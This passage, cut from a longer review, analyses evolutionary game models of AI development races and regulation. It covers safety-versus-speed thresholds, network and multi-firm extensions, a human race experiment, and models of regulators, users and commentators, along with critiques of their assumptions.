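A regulator would need to know both *s* and *p* to tell which zone its industry is in, but data on the race are hard to obtain, which is partly why Han and colleagues turned to theory. The formulas also favour speed more than the word "innovation" suggests. At a setback risk of 5%, an unsafe industry earns more than a safe one whenever skipping safety makes companies more than about 5% faster.

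This preference for speed comes from measuring payoffs per round. Finishing in two thirds of the time raises the prize per round by half, which is a reasonable way to value speed if the winner can immediately start another race of equal value. If companies cared only about total winnings, speed would help them beat a rival but would not make the prize larger. Two safe companies would then each earn *B*/2 and two unsafe companies (1 − *p*)*B*/2, so the safe industry would be better at any positive risk. The innovation zone would disappear, and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 0.67.

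### Getting stuck in the compliance zone

The result that regulation is unnecessary above 0.78 applies to the very long run. Even above 0.78, a lone safe company in an unsafe industry earns less than its rivals because it never wins a prize. Safe companies start to earn more than unsafe ones only when there are enough of them to race one another.

At a setback risk of 0.8, with the values Han and colleagues use for their short race, about 40 of the 100 companies must be safe before a safe company earns more than an unsafe one. Under their formula, a single safe company then has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of converting the rest. An unsafe takeover of a safe industry is even less likely, so safe play has nearly all of the long-run share. But an industry that started out unsafe would almost certainly stay unsafe for any period that matters to a regulator.

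The switch is easier when companies copy each other more randomly. Han and colleagues also say that it may be useful to encourage the right behaviour in the compliance zone so that companies adopt it faster. Their model seems to support the stronger claim that a temporary rule could move the industry to safe play by making most companies switch together, and that these companies would then have no reason to switch back when the rule ended.

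### Why long races are different

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so companies compete for the income. The speed advantage no longer affects which uniform industry earns more. The chance of being found out made almost no difference in the short race, but it becomes important here because a company that is found out loses income but not the prize.

Suppose the income is 4, safe play costs 1, and unsafe companies have a 50% chance of being found out each round. Two safe companies earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe ones earn 1.5(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the setback risk, which is more than 1 if *p* is below 0.33. But when an unsafe company races a safe one, it earns only 1.2(1 − *p*), while the safe company earns 1.8 because it takes all the income whenever its rival is found out. Copying therefore favours safe play at any setback risk, even where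 the companies would earn more if they all took risks.

The dilemma is reversed in this part of a long race, and Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking there, for example by monitoring companies less closely. In a short race, closer monitoring of this kind achieves little. Their short-race results did not change even when they tested a harsher version, in which a company loses its income for many rounds after being found out. A penalty that could take away the prize could change those results, because it would work like a higher setback risk. With *p* at 0.5 and *s* at 1.5, a 56% chance of losing the prize to the regulator would be enough for safe play to win out as companies copy each other's strategies.

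One of the long-race results arises because the payoff table, oddly, includes no setback risk for Conditionally Safe when it retaliates, even though it then plays unsafe in nearly every round. With no monitoring, Conditionally Safe therefore beats Always Unsafe at any risk above 0.25, although a safe industry earns more than an unsafe one only above 0.5. If Conditionally Safe bore the risk of its own unsafe play, both thresholds would be 0.5 and this part of the reversed dilemma would disappear.

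### Penalties and rewards between companies

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models companies that can change their rivals' speed. A punishing company always plays safe and slows down a rival that has played unsafe, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarding company also plays safe, and speeds up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows down the company that does it.

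Punishment can work in the dilemma zone even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. If it is strong enough to stop both companies, copying favours safe play throughout the zone. A weaker punishment removes part of the zone. With *s* at 1.5, taking 0.75 off both speeds lowers the upper threshold from 0.78 to about 0.67. The unsafe company still wins the prize but takes longer to do so, which lowers its payoff per round.

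Punishment that takes little from the punisher and slows offenders a lot makes companies play safe even in the innovation zone, where they would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards don't cause over-regulation, but they are usually no better than punishment at reducing unsafe play in the dilemma zone. They do better only when they take a lot from the giver and speed up the recipient by even more. Companies that reward others also remain rare, because an ordinary safe company can accept rewards without giving any. They matter mainly as an intermediate step, since an unsafe industry can turn to rewarding and then to ordinary safe play.

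Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. This advice follows from their definition of welfare, which treats excessive caution as being as much of a failure as excessive risk. It also assumes that companies penalize only unsafe rivals. They acknowledge that a company might have worse motives for slowing a competitor.

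### Unequal developers

Real companies don't all compete with one another to the same extent. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put up to 1,024 companies on networks where each company races and copies only its neighbours. The results barely changed on a square grid, where every company has the same number of neighbours, but they changed a great deal on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most companies have few. On these networks, the dilemma zone of the short race shrank but did not disappear, and long races needed very little regulation.

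The best-connected companies, or hubs, tended to play safe in short races, and their neighbours copied them. Cimpeanu and colleagues then forced some hubs to always play safe. In the dilemma zone, forcing a small number of hubs moved much of the population towards safety, while in the innovation zone it had less effect on risk-taking. In long races, forcing only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, usually made everyone safe, even where companies would have earned more by taking risks. A regulator might conclude that it can concentrate on a few influential companies.

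That conclusion depends heavily on how the simulation adds up payoffs. A hub with 40 neighbours keeps its winnings from 40 races, so it looks very successful to the companies around it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each company's payoff by its number of links, the scale-free networks behaved much like the uniform ones. Dividing arguably describes the largest AI developers better, because they have limited staff and computing power and compete largely for the same prize, so having more links would mean facing more rivals without having more prizes to win.

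### Competition when disaster is shared

Han and colleagues also extended the race to more than two companies. With *N* companies, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/*s*, while the upper one rises to 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With *s* at 1.5, the upper threshold is 0.78 for two companies, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. It rises because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe company, which then wins. Adding companies therefore makes them less safe only when the setback risk is high. Going from two companies to five changes their behaviour at a risk of 0.85, but not at 0.5, where two companies would already be unsafe.

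*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

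This last result can't occur in Han and colleagues' short race, where safe play wins once the risk is high enough. The results differ because the models differ in who suffers the disaster. In Han and colleagues' model, the setback falls on the careless company, which can avoid it by being careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a catastrophe hits every firm, whoever causes it, so a firm can't protect itself by dropping out. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

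Suppose, as a simplified example, that four firms are already racing to build AGI. The winner's AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. Otherwise, the winner gains 10. A fifth firm has an expected loss of 20 if it stays out. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it has the same expected loss but also an expected gain of 1.6. It should therefore join, however large the catastrophe is, because joining doesn't change its expected loss from a catastrophe. The example leaves out the extra danger that the fifth firm adds by making the others hurry, which is a further reason for a regulator to limit the number of firms.

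In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work, and more likely when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore do harm in an industry with few firms. They also find that a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down. Han and colleagues' short race rules out such a commitment, since a safe company always loses to an unsafe one.

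*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop at any time, and whose profits both end if the leading technology causes a disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of technology, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will prefer to stop too. If the firms learn this too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. A regulator that could verify a pause quickly might therefore achieve more than one that only imposed penalties. However, Fudenberg and Koh also find that somewhat faster detection can backfire when the firms are unsure whether to trust each other.

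Another option is to hold companies liable for the shared losses they cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes conditions in which firms rush to deploy AI at an expected loss, and argues that well-designed private liability would deter them. Liability would make the setback in Han and colleagues' model more realistic, at least for accidents after which the company still exists to pay.

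### What the robustness checks cover

An AI disaster can harm companies other than the one that caused it. Han and colleagues account for this in their supporting analysis by letting an unsafe company's setback also destroy some or all of a safe rival's payoff. The two thresholds for a short race do not change. The pattern of three zones also remained when they tried different selection strengths.

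The check on shared setbacks is weaker than it sounds. A safe company that races an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so a setback can take only its small income, and companies in other races lose nothing. The test therefore doesn't reproduce the industry-wide catastrophe in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model or in the older race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the older model, in which a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. In long races, however, companies play unsafe more often when the setback is shared. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which had people play the race, also kept the setback private.

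The definition of welfare matters more for the policy advice. Han and colleagues describe it as social welfare but calculate it as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else. We can add this harm to the short race by assuming that an unsafe company's setback harms outsiders by *h* times what a company earns in a safe industry. An all-safe industry is then better when *p* is greater than (*s* − 1)/(*s* + *h*). With *s* at 1.5 and *h* at 3, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.11. Companies still copy one another based on their own payoffs, so the upper threshold stays at 0.78, and regulation now helps at every risk between 0.11 and 0.78.

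Including outsiders' payoffs could also move the threshold the other way, because people who use AI may gain from having it sooner. Han and colleagues' robustness checks can't show which way the threshold would move, since they all use the developers' payoffs. The finding that copying can make companies less careful than they would like to be is more secure than the finding that regulation is harmful below 0.33.

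The model also treats each company as a single decision-maker. Companies in the model have no safety team that could lose an argument, hide a problem or run out of staff, and a company that copies a safe rival becomes safe at once. In the NASA simulations, an organisation could have a formal safety authority and still become more dangerous as that authority lost credibility. The race model can't represent the difference between formal authority and actual influence, so it may overestimate how quickly a rule changes what a company does.

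None of the robustness checks models what happens inside a company. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only the extremes of safe and unsafe development. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list the interaction of firms, users and regulators as an open research question. They also call for models with several levels, from individual agents to organisations. Their reason is that AI agents may act together on behalf of the company that owns them, but the same structure could give a safety team and a product team separate payoffs inside one company.

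## The race model tested on human players

In Han and colleagues' race model, simulated companies copy whoever earns more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave under similar pressure by paying volunteers to race each other. Han also led the work on the original model. The results support the model's general idea that people react to a rival's choices, but the model's main settings predict the volunteers' behaviour badly.

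### The game

Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The software paired them at random and told them that each represented a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps. Each choice also earned some income:

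| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These payoffs come from the original model, with a shared income of 4 and a safety cost of 1. Nobody monitors the players, so Unsafe pays 1.4 more in the round whatever the rival does.

The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 0.2 chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players never knew which round would be the last. The average length under this rule is nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly said ten. Whoever had taken more steps won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it. Each unit was worth 2 pence, so the prize was £2 and the gain from one Unsafe move was about 3 pence.

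At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 0.6, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 0.4 chance of a setback. The same rule applied to tied players, but losers faced no such risk.

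### Three risks and three zones

Fernández Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. At this speed advantage, the original model's thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, so the three risks fall in its innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, respectively.

In the version played by people, Unsafe play helps a player beat a rival but, unlike in the original model, doesn't end the race any sooner. This difference moves these thresholds. Over nine rounds, two players who are always Safe have an expected payoff of 59 each, and two who are always Unsafe have one of 68 each before any setback. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that the Safe pair does better once the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 0.13.

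We can calculate the upper threshold as for the original race, by adding up what each type earns against both types of rival. An always-Safe player earns 59 against another Safe player and 5.4 against an Unsafe one, a total of 64.4. The Unsafe player's total before setbacks is 121.6 + 68 = 189.6. Once setbacks are included, the two totals are equal at a maximum risk of 0.66. The three risks still fall in the three zones, although 0.1 is only just inside the innovation zone.

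However, these thresholds compare players who never change their move, and people can do better by mixing Safe and Unsafe moves. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 0.9 and the rival always plays Safe. A player who opens with one Unsafe move and then plays Safe wins by half a step. The chance of a setback is 0.1, so the player's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. The original model had no such strategy. We should therefore expect some Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 0.9 from people who understand the game.

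### The preregistered tests

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the study in May 2024, recording their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting the data. This makes it harder to mistake a chance pattern for a predicted one. They expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 0.9 than at 0.6, and expected players' attitudes to risk to predict how often they played Unsafe.

The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round onwards, participants played Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the risk was 0.6 and 56.4% of the time when it was 0.9. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly six percentage points on the difference. The study could therefore have missed a small effect of risk, but it would have detected a change anywhere near as large as the switch to Safe play that the original model predicts between the dilemma zone and the compliance zone.

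To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice didn't predict Unsafe play. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human data in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a study mainly of language models playing this game, and found a correlation of −0.015 between gamble choice and Unsafe play. They also reproduced the main regression almost exactly. Since Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, the reanalysis is a useful check on the calculations but not an independent replication.

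The preregistration didn't include the maximum risk of 0.1. Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing that many participants opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rivals. They revised the model to allow for this, and the revised model predicted clearer differences at lower risks. Participants did play Unsafe more often at 0.1, in 64.0% of their decisions, and simple tests found significant differences from both higher risks. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages and the regressions agree on this one.)

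This result is weaker than it looks. The simple tests treat the two members of a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. The effect of risk is not significant in the regressions, which account for the pairing and for participants' backgrounds. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that the course of the race explains later choices better than the risk level does, but risk has no significant effect even in the regression that leaves out the course of the race.

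The groups also differed in nationality. The experimenters ran the three risk levels one after another, and South Africans made up 69% of the group at 0.1, 23% at 0.6 and 43% at 0.9. Nationality had no significant effect in the regressions, but randomly assigning players to the three levels would have addressed the problem more convincingly.

### What the exploratory analysis found

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. They used logistic regressions, which estimate how much each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe move. Three factors stood out, but because nobody had specified these tests in advance, the results are better treated as hypotheses for the next experiment.

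The rival's last move was the clearest predictor of a player's choice. In the regression without interactions between the factors, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. Given how common Unsafe play was overall, this means players chose Unsafe roughly 67% of the time after an Unsafe move by the rival and 46% after a Safe one. Random pairing makes the pattern more credible, since two strangers have little reason to play alike unless they influence each other.

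The influence could run in either direction, though. A player determined to play Unsafe may provoke the rival into doing the same, and the player's next Unsafe move then follows the rival's without being a response to it. The paper warns against reading the estimates as causal for a similar reason. The estimated effect of the rival's last move also depends on the method. It is smaller and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline.

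The evidence on race position, which gave the paper its title, is more fragile. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's opening move. But after a player's own Unsafe move, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. One explanation is that frequent Unsafe play had put them ahead. Pham and colleagues found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

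Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the extra Unsafe play by trailing players to a fear of falling behind. The game's rules could also explain it. Losers can't suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher income from Unsafe play without that risk. At a maximum risk of 0.9, losing can even be better than tying. Two players who always choose Unsafe tie and earn 6.8 each on average. If one of them instead opens with Safe and then plays Unsafe, that player finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and earns 16.6 on average. A real company that loses a race would still be liable for the unsafe product it had released along the way.

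The third factor was the opening move. The odds of later Unsafe play were about a third higher for participants who opened with Unsafe than for the others. This effect weakened when the regression also included the rival's last move and the race position. This could mean that early choices influence later play, or that some people prefer Unsafe from the start.

Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each human choice from the maximum risk, the round number, the gap between the players and both players' previous moves. Together, these factors leave most of the behaviour unexplained. The program's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to Safe and Unsafe choices, was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

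### Fitting the evolutionary model

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a version of the evolutionary model for the experimental game. It keeps the three strategies from the original race and adds one that opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move. They call it Conditionally Antisocial Safe. At the model's reference settings, selection strength is 2, and players switch strategy at random with a probability of 0.02. Pham and colleagues report what the model predicts at those settings:

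| Maximum risk | Unsafe play, model at reference settings | Unsafe play, participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.6 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model predicts that Unsafe play barely changes between 0.1 and 0.6, then falls sharply between 0.6 and 0.9. Participants showed some difference between 0.1 and 0.6 but no such fall between 0.6 and 0.9. Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of 0.6, which is just below the point where the model switches to Safe play.

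Fernández Domingos and Han set the probability of random change to 0.05, then searched for the selection strength, β, that best matched the data, and found 0.01. Putting the original and fitted values of β into the original model's copying rule shows how large a change this is.

| Difference in payoff *d* | Worth in the experiment | Chance of copying, β = 2 | Chance of copying, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
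| 1 | 2 pence | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20 pence | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 50 | £1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 100 | £2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

At the reference settings, players reliably abandon a strategy that earns 20 pence less, but at the best fit, a 20 pence difference barely affects their choice. Even when the difference is as large as the whole prize, a player with the worse strategy has a 27% chance of keeping it, and a player with the better strategy has the same chance of switching to the worse one. Small biases toward the better strategy add up over many comparisons, so payoffs still affect which strategies become common, but much less than at the reference settings.

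Lowering the selection strength also makes the data easier to fit for an uninteresting reason. If copying were completely random, the model would predict 50% Unsafe play at every risk level, because the four strategies would be equally common on average and each has a counterpart that makes the opposite moves. The participants' rates were between 56% and 64%, so a model with mostly random copying is already close to them.

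The results at a risk of 0.9 are especially hard to explain with the model. Always playing Unsafe earns so little at that risk that, by a rough calculation from the payoffs, copying success should push Unsafe play below 50%, but participants were above 50% on average. The model can get closest to their behaviour with almost no selection.

The fit shows that these four strategies, with enough randomness, can produce about as much Unsafe play as people chose, and somewhat more of it at the lowest risk than at higher risks. Fernández Domingos and Han claim little more than this qualitative match. The match is weak support for the model because they added the fourth strategy after seeing how people played, then adjusted the selection strength to fit three rates, two of which were almost the same.

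Each participant played one race against one rival and never learned how other strategies had performed, so they could not follow the model's copying rule. The model's fit to the data therefore doesn't confirm that people copy successful strategies. Selection strength here measures how noisy the model must be to resemble the data.

Other experiments have measured copying directly. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks*, players were more likely to copy a neighbour's strategy when it had earned much more than their own. They also switched strategies when none of their neighbours was playing a different one. This random switching declined over time but remained substantial. These findings are broadly consistent with the copying rule and with a fairly high rate of random change, but they come from a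 different game.

Adding noise to a model doesn't always bring its results closer to human behaviour. In the ultimatum game, a common test of fairness, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* reports that its simulation matched human offers less well when the rate of random change was raised. A harder test of the race model would be to set the noise level using one set of races and then predict the sequence of moves in another.

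### From paid individuals to companies

The participants were strangers who played for about 20 minutes for a £2 prize. They couldn't talk to each other, build a reputation or harm anyone else. A company's decision to skip a test passes through managers, engineers, lawyers and perhaps a safety team, and can affect the company for years.

The players' lack of response to higher risk seems the finding least likely to apply to companies. Someone earning pennies per round has little reason to work out the odds, while a company can pay people to do so, particularly if a regulator threatens a large fine. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stronger penalties would fail to influence companies.

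The response to a rival's last move is a better candidate. If it holds up in a preregistered test, it would show that people can start matching a rival's risky choices even when very little is at stake and they have no general taste for risk. Assuring a company's leaders that their rivals are being careful too might then change its behaviour more than replacing those leaders with more cautious people. But companies usually can't see a rival's safety work as clearly as the participants saw each other's moves, so they may respond to rumours or release dates instead.

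Averages are also less useful for an industry with only a few leading developers. Pham and colleagues found that individual participants' rates of Unsafe play covered nearly the whole possible range at every risk level. Very cautious and very reckless players partly offset each other in an average over hundreds of participants, but in a race between four or five companies, a single reckless one could set the pace for the rest.

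A closer test would have a small group play each company, with one member assigned to object to Unsafe moves. Experimenters could then see whether the group still listened to that member after the rival company pulled ahead.

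## Regulators, users and the press as players

The race model doesn't explain why anyone would make the effort to catch a careless company. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) treat regulators as players with their own costs and income, and find that regulators stop enforcing the rules without further incentives.

### Three populations and their payoffs

Their model is an evolutionary game with separate populations of users, developers and regulators. Each encounter involves one player from each population. The user either trusts and adopts an AI product or rejects it. The developer makes the product safe or unsafe, and the regulator either enforces the safety rules or doesn't. Players copy only members of their own population.

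A safe product is worth *U* to a user who adopts it, and an unsafe one is worth ε*U*, where ε can be negative. The developer earns *P* from an adopted product and pays *c* to make it safe. The regulator receives funding *R* when the user adopts the product, for instance through a tax on sales. Enforcement costs the regulator *e*. Punishing an unsafe developer costs the regulator a further *v* and the developer *F*.

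The table uses Alalawi and colleagues' values for low enforcement costs, with *U*, *P* and *R* at 4, *F* at 1.5, and *c*, *e* and *v* at 0.5. We set ε at −0.5, so a user loses 2 from an unsafe product.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Safe | Enforces | *U* = 4 | *P* − *c* = 3.5 | *R* − *e* = 3.5 |
| Trusts | Safe | Doesn't | *U* = 4 | *P* − *c* = 3.5 | *R* = 4 |
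| Trusts | Unsafe | Enforces | ε*U* = −2 | *P* − *F* = 2.5 | *R* − *e* − *v* = 3 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Doesn't | ε*U* = −2 | *P* = 4 | *R* = 4 |
| Rejects | Safe | Enforces | 0 | −*c* = −0.5 | −*e* = −0.5 |
| Rejects | Safe | Doesn't | 0 | −*c* = −0.5 | 0 |
| Rejects | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −*e* = −0.5 |
| Rejects | Unsafe | Doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why enforcement lapses

Suppose everyone starts in the first row, with trusting users, safe developers and regulators that enforce. A regulator that stops enforcing earns 4 instead of 3.5, because its funding depends on whether people use AI and not on how well it does its job. Other regulators copy it. Once enforcement is rare, a developer that cuts corners also earns 4 instead of 3.5, so unsafe products spread. Users who adopt them lose 2, so they do better by rejecting AI, and everyone ends up in the last row, earning nothing.

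The timing depends on three quantities. Let *x* be the share of users who trust, *y* the share of developers who are safe and *z* the share of regulators who enforce. The average gain from each of these choices is:

- for a user who trusts, *U*(*y* + ε(1 − *y*))
- for a developer who is safe, −*c* + *Fxz*
- for a regulator who enforces, −*e* − *vx*(1 − *y*)

A choice spreads while its gain is positive. In this example, trust spreads while more than a third of developers are safe, and safety spreads while *x* times *z* is more than a third. The regulator's gain is negative whatever the others do. A heavier fine keeps developers safe at lower levels of enforcement, which delays the collapse but can't prevent it.

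If unsafe products are still somewhat useful (ε is positive), users don't leave. The model then settles into a state where everyone adopts unsafe products that nobody checks.

The collapse depends on there being many regulators that users can't tell apart. A single agency that looked ahead would see that it could earn 3.5 indefinitely by enforcing, or 4 for a while and then nothing if it didn't enforce. The model therefore fits private audit firms better than a national agency with no competitors. Alalawi and colleagues give such firms as an example of self-interested regulators.

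### Paying regulators for catches

One remedy is for the government to reward a regulator each time it catches an unsafe developer whose product people have adopted. With a reward *w*, the gain from enforcing becomes −*e* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*w* − *v*). Alalawi and colleagues set *w* − *v* at 1.5 in their runs of this version. If all users trust the products, regulators then gain from enforcing whenever more than a third of products are unsafe.

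However, regulators stop enforcing the rules once developers make their products safe, because with nobody left to catch, enforcement costs money and earns no rewards. Unsafe products then return, regulators can earn rewards again by enforcing the rules, and developers respond by making their products safe. In some runs this cycle continued indefinitely while users kept trusting AI. In others, which started with different shares of players using each strategy, users never came to trust AI.

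Over a cycle in which all users trust, the average share of unsafe products is *e*/(*w* − *v*) and the average share of regulators enforcing is *c*/*F*. Both are a third with these values. Doubling the fine would halve enforcement but leave the share of unsafe products unchanged. Doubling *w* − *v*, or halving the cost of enforcement, would halve the share of unsafe products. A government that uses this remedy should therefore focus more on its regulators' incentives than on the size of the fine.

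Users gain from trusting during such a cycle if the harm from an unsafe product is less than twice the benefit from a safe one. In our example, they gain 2 on average. Alalawi and colleagues call the pattern a stable limit cycle, which would mean that larger and smaller swings converge on the same size. But their equations give closed loops when all users trust, and the size of each loop depends on the starting point, so an industry that begins with wide swings keeps having them.

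According to the paper, an industry whose developers all stay safe after enforcement has ended is also stable if unsafe products harm users. This conflicts with the paper's own stability formula, because a developer in that industry can save 0.5 by cutting corners, with no risk of a fine.

These results come from equations for very large populations that leave out chance. Alalawi and colleagues also modelled populations of 100 with some randomness in the copying. When enforcement was cheap and unsafe products still had some value, large enough rewards led to a mixture of safe and unsafe development, with regulators enforcing part of the time. When unsafe products harmed users, nobody adopted AI, whatever the reward. This is probably because, as in the race model, each population nearly always follows a single strategy. The cycle then includes periods when every product is unsafe and users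 leave, and once they have left, no single player gains by changing strategy.

### Users who check the regulator

In the other remedy, users can see each regulator's reputation before they decide whether to adopt a product, and they adopt it only if its regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that stops enforcing then saves 0.5 but loses its funding of 4.

The gain from enforcing becomes −*e* + *Rx* + (*w* − *v*)*x*(1 − *y*), which equals *R* − *e* when all users follow this policy and all developers are safe. The industry can therefore settle with trust, safety and enforcement all in place if the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement and the fine exceeds the cost of safety. The regulator doesn't need a reward for catching unsafe developers. When enforcement cost little, this worked in the small populations at every level of reward, even when unsafe products harmed users.

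Conditional trust can also help an industry recover after it has collapsed. When no regulator enforces the rules, users who check reputations adopt nothing, so they do no worse than users who always reject AI. Their share can therefore grow by chance. In our example, once they make up more than a seventh of users, a regulator gains by starting to enforce, even if every developer is unsafe and regulators get no reward for catching them. Developers may then become safe to avoid the fine, though some users may be harmed and leave before developers change.

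The remedy fails when enforcement is expensive. Alalawi and colleagues raise its cost to 5, above the regulator's funding of 4, as might happen if checking an advanced system required scarce experts and computing power. Without a reward, regulators stop enforcing and cautious users go without AI. This leaves users worse off if unsafe products would still have been of some value to them. A large enough reward brings enforcement back, but only as part of a cycle.

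Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should build up their own capacity to evaluate AI systems and help people tell which regulators are reliable. They suggest keeping a register of the evaluations each system has been through and asking evaluators to record their planned tests in advance. These measures seem sensible, but the model assumes that users already have accurate information about regulators and get it for free, which is the hardest part to achieve.

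### When investigation replaces enforcement

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators as a fourth population to supply this information. Commentators, such as journalists and other opinion leaders, advise users on whether to adopt a product. They can either pay for an investigation that always finds the truth or guess. Users either follow the advice or reject AI.

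A commentator whose advice is right gains reputation worth *G*, and one whose advice is wrong loses *L*. Suppose an investigation takes effort worth *k* and a guess is wrong with probability *q*. An investigator then earns *G* − *k*, while a guesser earns (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average. If all users follow the advice, investigating is better than guessing when *k* is less than *q*(*G* + *L*).

In the paper's examples, *q* is 0.5 and *L* is often 1. An investigation that costs 0.5 is then worthwhile for any positive *G*, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if *G* is more than 9. If only some users follow the advice, the reputation at stake shrinks in proportion, so a press that few people listen to has less reason to investigate.

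What happens next depends on whom the commentators investigate.

| Commentators investigate | Outcome that can last | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Safe products and full adoption, without enforcement | Income from sales exceeds the cost of safety |
| Regulators | Safe products and full adoption, with enforcement | Funding exceeds the cost of enforcement, and the fine exceeds the cost of safety |

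When commentators investigate developers, accurate reporting can replace enforcement. Users adopt only products that the commentators have found to be safe, so a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one nothing. This is a stronger incentive than the fine, which leaves an unsafe developer with 2.5. Regulators have no reason to pay for enforcement and stop. The outcome is the same however expensive enforcement is, which makes this arrangement attractive for technologies that regulators can't afford to check. (The text of the paper assigns the conditions for this outcome to a different one, but its table of stability values agrees with the account here.)

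When commentators investigate regulators, they instead support enforcement by giving users the information needed for conditional trust. The arrangement works under the same conditions as before, as long as the investigation is also worth its cost. If enforcement costs more than the regulator's funding, exposing lax regulators doesn't make other regulators enforce the rules.

Once commentary has replaced enforcement by regulators, only commentators' investigations keep products safe. If commentators start guessing instead, and half their guesses are wrong, a safe developer earns 1.5 and an unsafe one 2, because unsafe products get good reviews as often as safe ones. In the small-population version of the model, Balabanova and colleagues found that factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when commentators had little reputation to gain or lose.

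The model probably also makes good reporting look easier to sustain than it is, because it keeps *q* fixed. If almost every product were safe, a commentator could recommend everything and rarely be wrong. Investigating would then add little to a commentator's reputation, and commentators might stop doing it, just as regulators in the earlier model stop enforcing when there are no violations to catch. Commentators in the model also receive no money from developers, so they have no financial reason to praise an unsafe product.

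Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles, and their choices matched the equations only in part.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule can fail even if regulators always enforce it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study how a rule's effect depends on which company has to comply. In their model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then invests in the system's safety and performance, the specialist adds to them, and the two share the revenue. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

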